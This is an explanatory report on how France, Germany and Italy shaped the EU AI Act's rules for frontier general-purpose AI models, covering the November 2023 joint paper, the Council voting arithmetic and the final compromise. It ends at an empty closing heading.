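# France, Germany and Italy on EU frontier AI rules across changes of national leadership

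## The EU's rules for frontier AI models and how governments vote on them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The heaviest duties in that part fall on the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, the governments of Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for such models in a joint paper. The final law still contains binding rules, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

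The positions of the three largest member states may have followed their leaders, their domestic AI companies or something else. The years since the joint paper offer some evidence, because Germany changed its chancellor and leading party, France went through five prime ministers under one president, and Italy kept the same prime minister. If leaders decided the positions, Germany's should have shifted in May 2025 and Italy's should have stayed steady. If domestic AI companies decided them, each government's position should have tracked those companies' interests whoever held office. Bargains between coalition parties, the weight of each state's vote and alarm after AI incidents could also have played a part, and several of these causes may have worked together. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the law demands, whom it applies to and how national governments get a say in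 it.

### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act has two largely separate parts. The larger one regulates what people do with AI. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. A company that sells such a system has to manage its risks, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the product against the law's requirements before it goes on sale. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to December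 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The other part regulates models, whatever their eventual use. If a bank and a games studio build on the same model, the duties in this part still fall on the company that developed it, which the law calls the provider. The European Commission uses a rule of thumb, set out in its *General FAQ*, to decide which models count as general-purpose. The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer), and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, because a large model can be too narrow to qualify and a smaller one can be broad enough.

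All GPAI providers must meet the lower tier's duties. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

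That exemption does not cover the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law relies on the amount of computation used in training. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for the lower tier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

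Article 55 holds the additional duties, and they are the ones that people usually mean by "frontier AI rules". In the version reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
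- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers in either tier can use the July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories get a simpler procedure, though no legal presumption that they comply.

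### Who enforces which part

National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, and the Commission alone enforces the rules on GPAI models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate a notifying authority, which accredits the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which can inspect systems afterwards and impose fines. By March 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. EU legislators cited the delay in setting up the national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

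The rules for AI models kept to their original schedule. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said it would talk with providers first and hold its formal powers in reserve. Those powers allow it to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to source code and model weights, and in urgent cases the Commission may keep a model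 off the market before it has opened formal proceedings.

The digital omnibus has since shifted some supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems built on a GPAI model when both come from the same corporate group, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The exceptions are mainly in sectors that a specialised national regulator already supervises.

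France, Germany and Italy each administer part of the rules for high-risk AI systems, and can staff that work well or badly, but they have no such control over the rules for frontier models. A French minister who dislikes how a French model developer is treated has no French regulator to turn to, only France's seat on the European AI Board, where each member state has one representative and whose role is to advise and coordinate. A government that wants different frontier rules therefore has to get them when the EU writes or amends the law. The high-risk rules apply to hospitals, banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, while the upper tier of the model rules concerns a handful of developers, most of them American. A government could reasonably want to soften one part and leave the other alone, so a call to "loosen the AI Act" is hard to interpret without knowing which part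 the speaker means.

### From a ministry to a vote

The Commission drafts EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, then amend and adopt them together. In each country, a ministry works out the government's position in consultation with other affected ministries and sends instructions to the country's diplomats in Brussels. If different coalition parties run those ministries and can't agree, the diplomats are left without a clear position.

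In Brussels, a working party of national officials examines the draft first. It goes through the text line by line and has no formal deadline, according to EUmonitor's *The decision-making process in the Council of the European Union*. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications. When it met on 5 July 2023, Spain had just taken over the Council's rotating presidency and wanted to sound out the other governments before talks with the Parliament later that month, Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported. Disputes that the officials cannot resolve go to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU.

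Coreper also approves the mandate for the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, where the presidency speaks for all 27 governments. Individual governments influence the talks from outside, through the mandate and the possibility that they will vote against the result. On 1 December 2023, less than two weeks after the press reported the joint paper, the ambassadors gave the Spanish presidency a revised mandate for what they hoped would be the last round. According to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*, foundation models, as GPAI models were then called, were the thorny issue still open.

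The Council adopted its first position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, so governments had to work out much of their thinking on large models during the procedure. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May 2024. The digital omnibus went through the same procedure faster. The ambassadors adopted the Council's position on 13 March 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported, and the Council took its final decision on 29 June.

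### Why three large states need a fourth

The Council decides most EU laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention has the effect of a vote against, so a coalition government that cannot agree on a position can abstain and still help block a law.

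The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. Germany has 18.47 per cent of the EU's population, France 15.18 and Italy 13.19, for a total of 46.84 per cent. If these three opposed a law and the other 24 states supported it, the supporters would easily pass the first test but fall well short on the second. They have about 240 million of the EU's 452 million people, or 53.16 per cent, and need 65. The law would still pass, because at least four states must oppose it to block it. If Malta, with 574,250 inhabitants or 0.13 per cent of the EU's population, also opposed the law, it would fail.

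These proportions have hardly changed. The three countries' population shares for 2023, the year of the joint paper, add up to 47.07 per cent in Agence Europe's *Updated population figures of EU Member States for calculation of qualified majority* (2022). The three governments therefore always needed one more country, even a small one, to have a veto.

If one of the three drops out, the other two need more support from elsewhere to block a proposal. Germany and France together have 33.65 per cent of the EU's population and would need two more states with a little over 1.35 per cent between them. Germany and Italy would need another 3.34 per cent. France and Italy would need another 6.63 per cent, roughly the combined population of Romania and Belgium. Losing Germany would therefore leave the largest gap to fill.

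A veto is also a limited power. To pass a text they favour, the three would need twelve more states and another 18.16 per cent of the population, as well as the Parliament's consent. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers in the law. Under the EU treaties, the Council needs a qualified majority to object to such an act, so a blocking minority cannot stop it.

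The Council makes most decisions without a formal vote because of a strong habit of consensus, according to *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, a study from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS). When a presidency sees a blocking minority forming, it normally changes the text before a vote. Voting records are therefore poor evidence of what a government wanted. Position papers, ministers' statements and press reports from the negotiations are better evidence, although governments write the papers and statements for an audience.

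### Who governed when

The table lists the heads of government from the joint paper onwards. Emmanuel Macron has been president of France throughout. He represents the country at EU summits, while the ministers who vote in the Council belong to the prime minister's government.

| Country | Head of government | Took office | Own party | Partners on taking office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Olaf Scholz | December 2021 | SPD (centre-left) | Greens, FDP (liberal) |
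| Germany | Friedrich Merz | May 2025 | CDU (centre-right) | CSU (its Bavarian sister party), SPD |
| France | Élisabeth Borne | May 2022 | Renaissance (Macron's party) | Centrist allies |
| France | Gabriel Attal | January 2024 | Renaissance | Centrist allies |
| France | Michel Barnier | September 2024 | Les Républicains (centre-right) | Macron's centrist bloc |
| France | François Bayrou | December 2024 | MoDem (centrist) | Macron's centrist bloc, Les Républicains |
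| France | Sébastien Lecornu | September 2025 | Renaissance | Centrist allies, ministers from Les Républicains |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | October 2022 | Brothers of Italy (right-wing) | League, Forza Italia |

Lecornu was still prime minister on 2 December 2026, when he was planning a smaller cabinet to save money, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Franséische Premier wëll Regierung mat manner Ministeren ëmbauen, fir Suen ze spueren* (2026). He has governed without an absolute majority in parliament. Vignal (2026), in *Budget, fin de vie, crises, tests antidrogue et ambitions*, credited him with passing a budget but found that he had been unable to carry out large reforms, with one exception.

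These cases are weak evidence of how leaders affect policy. Only Germany changed its leading party, and even there the SPD sat in both coalitions. The question had also changed, since Scholz's government argued over whether frontier rules should exist, while Merz inherited a law that already contained them. In France, Barnier came from outside Macron's camp, but he lasted three months and depended on that camp to govern. Italy had no change of leader, so it is hard to separate what Meloni wanted from what any Italian government would have wanted. If France's position stayed the same under five prime ministers, that would suggest prime ministers had little influence on it, but it would not show whether the president, the companies or the ministries kept it in place.

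## The November 2023 joint paper against binding rules for foundation models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for foundation models. The Council added the first ones. As Kohn and van Neerven recount in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), France's Council presidency in 2022 drafted duties for general-purpose AI that might become part of a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency after it proposed the full set of high-risk duties for such AI. Both sets of duties still depended on a possible high-risk use, a condition the European Parliament removed in June 2023.

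Article 28b of the Parliament's text applied to every foundation model, regardless of its use. Developers would have had to reduce risks, give complete documentation to companies building on their models, and let independent experts test the models before release and regularly afterwards. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe summarised the article this way in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), a letter to Le Monde that they signed with eleven other AI specialists. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher expected that the May draft of the article would probably have forced models such as GPT-3 off the market immediately. The signatories of the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), including Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association, asked European decision-makers to revise the draft.

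At the trilogue of 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). The Parliament gave up identical rules for all models, and the strictest duties would fall on the most powerful ones, most of which came from outside Europe. The Spanish presidency put this into a draft dated 5 November. All developers would document what their models could and couldn't do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council and the Parliament still disagreed about how to identify those models, with the Council wanting the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force and the Parliament wanting them in the law itself.

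### The Rome meeting and the breakdown of talks

On 30 October, between the trilogue and the Spanish draft, the three countries' economy ministers met industry representatives in Rome. Adolfo Urso of Italy hosted Robert Habeck of Germany and Bruno Le Maire of France. They had started these meetings in Berlin that June to discuss critical raw materials. The Italian Embassy in Paris published their joint statement as *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*. Most of it concerned industrial policy: venture capital, less paperwork for cross-border projects, and a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models. Habeck was more specific about the AI Act, saying that he and his colleagues wanted innovation-friendly rules that included general-purpose AI, and that rules belonged "where specific risks arise in application".

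The joint paper repeats a passage of the Rome statement almost word for word. Both texts call for innovation-friendly, risk-based rules and for "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies" so that Europe can innovate, and both capitalise "Companies". The paper therefore very probably grew out of the economy ministries' work for Rome. In Germany, the Economy Ministry, which is responsible for industry, was in charge of the AI Act together with the Digital Ministry.

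The talks broke down on Friday 10 November, when the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models. Table.Media reported in *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) that the Spanish presidency had come without a clear negotiating mandate. Kohn and van Neerven trace the cause to the Council's Telecommunications Working Party, where they say France, Germany and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models on 9 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance when he left the room, but five days later he put it at 50 per cent (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

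The governments circulated their paper on Saturday 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn, as did Kohn and van Neerven, though the term fits the Council as a whole better than the three governments. The Council had been ready to regulate general-purpose AI since 2022. Habeck, however, had publicly stated the core of the new position eleven days before the walkout, and Agence Europe noted that the three governments had already distanced themselves from the Spanish approach in the preceding weeks. The paper still came very late in the negotiations, less than three weeks before the last planned trilogue.

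### What the three governments proposed

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models but endorsed the rest of the law. They acknowledged the need for a "comprehensive regulation of AI systems" and did not object to the duties for high-risk uses. On models, they wrote that the AI Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as ...", because the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

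The three governments therefore distinguished between a model and a general-purpose AI system, a finished product that people can use for many things. They accepted regulation of the system. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that the law would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles from the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of large industrial democracies had agreed on guidance for developers of advanced AI. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk category. Both precedents were voluntary, although the paper called its proposed self-regulation "mandatory".

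Each developer would have to draw up a model card, a standard description of a model, and make it available. The card would contain the information needed to understand the model's workings, capabilities and limits. The governments gave as examples the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming (adversarial testing). They based the list on what companies already did and left the standard to "best practices within the developers community".

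An "AI governance body" could help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first.

The governments also rejected a two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. According to a Reuters report carried in Euronews's *EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that customers might trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large, mostly American ones. Reuters attributed the idea of binding only large providers to the Parliament's June position, but that position covered all foundation models, and the tiers entered the negotiations in October.

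| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish draft, 5 November | Joint paper, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, without tiers | All, with extra duties for the most powerful | All, without tiers |
| Documentation | Complete documentation for companies that build on the model | Technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance | A model card based on industry practice |
| Testing | Independent experts, before release and regularly afterwards | Systemic-risk assessment and audits for the most powerful | Developers' own results, such as bias studies and red-teaming |

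### What would have been mandatory

Self-regulation normally means that companies write their own rules and decide whether to follow them, so "mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the proposal in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) but called it "regulated self-regulation". Reuters described it as voluntary commitments that would bind any provider who signed up, which is weaker than what the paper proposed.

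The governments identified one "mandatory element", the model card, which only had to address "some level of transparency and security". They asked for disclosure but set no level of safety that a model had to reach, so a developer might well have complied even if its card reported alarming test results.

Under the joint paper, sanctions were a remote prospect. They would have required an observation period of unspecified length, then repeated breaches that someone had observed and reported and the developer had failed to correct, and then an analysis and impact assessment of what had gone wrong. Even then, a sanction system only "could" follow. The clause also covered only breaches "concerning transparency requirements", so a developer that repeatedly neglected security would not have triggered it. Unless the Act had given the Commission the power to introduce fines, adding them later would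 have meant amending the law, and the same three governments would have needed only one more state in the Council to block the change.

In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement and described the proposal as lofty ethical principles with no external check. That goes a little too far, since the governments did foresee a supervisor and public disclosure of suspected violations, and a company that sells to banks or hospitals has reason to fear the publicity. But under the text the supervisor "could" check the model cards and did not have to, and the governments gave it no stated right to see the model or demand documents.

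The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies can ignore codes of conduct. Its example was X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because X had joined that code voluntarily, while the three governments wanted theirs to be compulsory. The institute's case against model cards was stronger. Google researchers had introduced the cards in 2019 and many developers already used them, so requiring them would have changed little, and a card contains the developer's own assessment, which no outsider has verified.

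Luciano Floridi of Yale's Digital Ethics Center and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the AI4People Institute, wrote in the institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), an open letter to Macron, Meloni and Scholz dated 26 November, that codes "even when mandatory" are insufficient, because companies that put little time or money into a code gain an advantage over those that take it seriously. They also expected each company or sector to write its own code, creating a patchwork of standards that would be more expensive for companies to follow and for regulators to supervise. A common set of G7 principles would have reduced the patchwork without removing the incentive to do the minimum.

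### Whether the risk lies in the use

The core of the governments' main argument is sound. The same model can write dialogue for a game or rank job applicants, and the second use can do far more harm. The company that builds the hiring tool knows who will use it and on whom, but the model's developer often doesn't. Bitkom argued that developers can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on their models. Duties about a particular use should therefore fall on the company that chooses it. The AI Act's high-risk rules already worked this way, and none of the critics wanted to abolish them.

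Bitkom also criticized the tiers, arguing that a model's size does not measure its risk. The German AI Association (2023) likewise called classification by computing power impractical and inflexible. Size is an imperfect guide to risk, since a large model can be harmless and a smaller one dangerous. But a threshold is meant to decide which developers must test their models, and the tests can then show whether a model is dangerous. A crude threshold can serve that purpose if developers can contest their model's classification, as the final law allows.

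The argument is weaker when the harm comes from the model itself. A company that builds a medical tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it can't see the training data or change how the developer trained the model. Bengio and colleagues wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. If the law placed nearly all duties on the companies that build on these models, European manufacturers could be held responsible for faults they had no way to find. In *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, compared this approach to inspecting a building's rooms one by one while ignoring its design.

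The governments had a partial answer: they wrote that the codes would use model cards to ensure a "flow of information in the value chain". The strength of this answer depended on what the cards contained, which the developers themselves would mostly have decided.

The German AI Association, with more than 400 member companies, some of them model developers, agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications. But it warned that companies using a model for high-risk purposes without sufficient documentation would face a liability risk they could not adequately manage. Fewer companies would then adopt AI. Those that still did might prefer the richest developers, which could promise to cover their legal costs, and smaller European developers would lose business. The association therefore wanted a modest binding rule for models, in the form of a defined list of minimum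 requirements for a defined set of developers.

A second problem is that some dangers do not depend on a model's declared use. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring tools, and a person asking a chatbot for such instructions fits none of them. The governments' scheme could address part of this danger, because they accepted rules for general-purpose systems, and the operator of ChatGPT can make it refuse such requests. The operator's safeguards do not help when a developer sells direct access to the model or publishes its weights. The only protections then are the developer's choices during training and its decision whether to release the model.

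The Centre for Future Generations went further and warned that foundation models might soon pose a serious risk of misuse "and perhaps even loss of control". This was a forecast in November 2023, and neither organisation supported its warning with test results. A sceptical minister could reasonably have asked for some, but self-regulation was a poor way to get them because it let developers choose what to test for and how much to publish.

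The argument that risk depends on how AI is used therefore justifies the high-risk rules, but it does not justify having no rules for models. A law can impose duties at both levels, as the Spanish draft did.

### Equal treatment and the small companies

The governments opposed tiers on grounds of trust, and their argument has some force because customers may well prefer a supplier that meets the same standard as its larger rivals. Bengio and colleagues, on the opposite side of the debate, made nearly the same point when they wrote that complying with EU rules would give European developers a label of trust and a competitive advantage. This argument supports equal rules but not weak ones, because a label that every developer could earn by describing its own model would give customers little reason to trust it.

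Small companies were divided by their place in the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 companies, welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, but asked for third-party assessment of the very large ones. Otherwise, it argued, the dominant providers would shift compliance work to their customers. It proposed to identify them by computing power, number of end users and number of business users, following the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), it asked for compliance "at the source". Like the three governments, the alliance opposed burdens on small developers, but it supported tiered rules and they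 did not.

Larger industry federations sided with the governments. France's Medef and Germany's BDI wrote to legislators arguing that model developers should face only basic transparency duties, and that disclosing how they used protected training data could expose trade secrets, according to Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*. Authors had the opposite interest, and the Netzwerk Autorenrechte, which represents 16,500 authors and translators, protested against Germany's new position in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung* to Scholz, Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing.

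Many critics attributed the paper to lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading French and German model developers. The tiered rules in the Spanish draft complicate that explanation, because the strictest duties would have fallen mainly on the two companies' American competitors.

### The reaction in Parliament and in public

The Parliament's negotiators rejected the proposal within days. An unnamed official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Voss, who belongs to Germany's CDU, then in opposition, objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which were exactly what the Parliament was asking for. If the governments wanted developers to do these things, they had little reason to keep the duties out of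 the law. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had suggested on 15 November that the details could move into later implementing acts, though he did not want that outcome.

AI experts also wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that an AI Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure", in a passage that Bareis quotes. Don't Spy EU and five other non-profit organisations wrote to Italy's government and parliament, asking why Italy, home to many open-source software companies, should align itself with two countries intent on protecting their own large technology firms. Table.Media reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities had also called for regulation of the models.

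A YouGov poll commissioned by Control AI, a campaign group that favours strict rules, suggested that the public agreed with the critics. More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and over 80 per cent of the 1,000 people questioned in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, as Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023). Few respondents can have had a settled view on whether the law should regulate models or applications, so the result is better evidence of distrust of AI companies than of opinion on the joint paper.

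The German ministries had made their public case when the paper appeared, before most of these letters. Wissing said in Inquirer Technology's report *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe could play "in the top AI league worldwide" only if it regulated the uses of AI and not the technology. Franziska Brantner, state secretary in Habeck's ministry, called the proposal a balance between opportunities and risks in a technological and legal terrain "that has not yet been defined". Her defence was the better one, because lawmakers who don't yet know which tests work have good reason not to fix them in a statute. That supports flexible rules that a regulator can update, but the governments had proposed to wait before deciding whether there should be any penalties at all.

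Table.Media reported that by 21 November a qualified majority in the Council for regulating foundation models by law looked out of reach. Two days earlier, the Commission had circulated a compromise that adopted the governments' proposal for model cards, applied it to all general-purpose models, and kept additional duties for those with systemic risk. The negotiators continued to work from that text.

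## How the joint paper changed the final AI Act

The final AI Act included binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but it made a code of practice the usual way to comply and allowed a first year without fines. It is less clear how far the joint paper produced those results, because negotiators were already discussing some of the changes that made the rules lighter before the governments circulated the paper.

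### From the joint paper to the December trilogue

The Commission's compromise of 19 November weakened the planned rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). At a technical meeting on 27 November, members of the European Parliament suggested sorting models by criteria that could change with the technology. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

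A day later, the presidency nevertheless sent the ambassadors a text with binding duties. The presidency's note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), called them "very limited obligations". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document the model, inform the companies building on it, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data and make the model's output detectable as AI-generated. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. A model would fall into this second group if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

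The joint paper influenced how providers could comply. A provider that followed a code approved by the Commission would have a presumption of conformity, so regulators would have to assume it met its duties unless they had evidence otherwise. A footnote also called for a passage on model cards, the only mandatory element of the joint paper.

France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach shortly before the ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved a mandate that included the 10^26 threshold. The three governments had therefore lost on their main point in the Council before it negotiated with the Parliament. It is unclear whether they gave way or could not find a fourth state to oppose it with them.

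The trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators provisionally settled the model rules in a first session of 22 hours, then spent most of their time on banned practices and police use of biometric identification. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the deal on models as close to the Commission's November compromise, with a clarification that the codes would complement the rules and not replace them. That clarification mattered a great deal to the three governments. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the whole negotiation at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023).

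The Council conceded several points. The threshold fell to 10^25, although the Parliament had wanted it lower still, according to the Belgian presidency's later analysis, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The codes lost their presumption of conformity, which now comes only from harmonised standards, the technical norms written by European standards bodies. The Council also lost some control over the threshold, because the final law has the Commission change it by delegated act, whereas the Council's mandate would have let national officials vote on any change in a committee.

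Other changes helped developers. The November text had required all providers to evaluate their models, but now only those in the upper tier have to. A model with 10,000 business users no longer enters the upper tier automatically, but having that many is one of several criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model itself.

### Why the three governments voted yes

The French, German and Italian governments received the deal coldly, and Macron publicly criticised it within days. Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and presented the final text on the 24th. The articles were already locked, and only the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, had been open to drafting. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv, wrote that the Belgians gave governments a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opponents to win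 changes or reject the deal.

Germany ended that attempt on 30 January, when Wissing, the digital minister, announced that the country would support the text and called it "an acceptable compromise", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. His coalition partners wanted the law, which left him alone in opposing it, and he gained no changes to the model rules in return for his support.

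Italy was unhappy with the agreement too, but it had just begun its year as president of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and did not want a public fight. Bertuzzi also pointed out that Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend.

That left France, whose government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, the culture ministry wanted protection for authors, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police. France eventually agreed "with strict conditions". It wanted the Commission to apply the law without hampering competitive models, protect trade secrets, spare companies excessive duties under the high-risk rules, and reassess the threshold and criteria for systemic risk.

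The Commission responded on the day of the vote, 2 February, with its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). It promised an expert group of national officials to help prevent the AI Act from duplicating existing product-safety law, a concern about high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it promised a template for the training-data summary that would balance trade secrets against copyright holders' rights. It also promised to consider, when updating the parameters for these models, that their performance "is evolving very rapidly". Table.Media reported that Germany and France had specifically asked for action on such practical questions.

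All 27 ambassadors then approved the law. The French economy ministry said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard", and Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* listed regular updates of the threshold and a recital protecting business secrets as gains. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), however, France backed down on its last two objections, that the copyright transparency rule was too broad and the threshold too low.

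The documents support Open Future's version. Both gains that France claimed were already in the Belgian presidency's analysis of 26 January, a week before the vote. France may well have won the passage on business secrets earlier that month, while the recitals could still be changed. But the threshold stayed the same, and the declaration did not commit the Commission to any particular number. Even so, France seems to have attached some value to the declaration. When ministers adopted the law in May, France repeated the Commission's promises in a formal statement, printed in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Austria was the only other government with a statement in that document.

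### Whether a blocking minority was within reach

*Council to vote on EU AI Act*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, accused France and Germany of trying to assemble a blocking minority in January. With Italy's support, they needed only one more state. Austria and Slovakia were the obvious candidates because both put concerns on record at the February vote.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, relayed reports that Austria, like Italy, leaned towards lighter rules for models. But Austria's own statement did not mention the model rules. It objected that the law left the police too much room to use biometric identification, that emotion recognition should have been banned, and that the provisions on testing AI with personal data were too loose. Slovakia asked for clearer definitions, international alignment and the freedom to regulate AI in non-professional activities, according to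 Bertuzzi.

Austria did not have to share France's view of models to help it oppose the law. Some German representatives had linked their possible opposition to the law's lack of a ban on biometric surveillance. EDRi found no evidence that Germany had fought for such a ban, and suspected that its real motive was dislike of the model rules. Until 30 January, governments that found the law too strict could in theory have allied with one that found it too lax.

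After Germany left, the remaining states were too small to form a blocking minority. France and Italy would have needed other states with more than 6 per cent of the EU's population, and Austria and Slovakia together have little more than 3. There is also no sign that either was ever ready to vote no, and the Belgian presidency refused to change the text, which suggests that it did not expect them to.

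Blocking the deal also risked delaying the high-risk rules that the three governments had endorsed and the police exceptions that the French interior ministry liked. The Parliament faced elections in June 2024, so a rejected deal might have had to wait for a new Parliament with different negotiators.

### The demands and the final law

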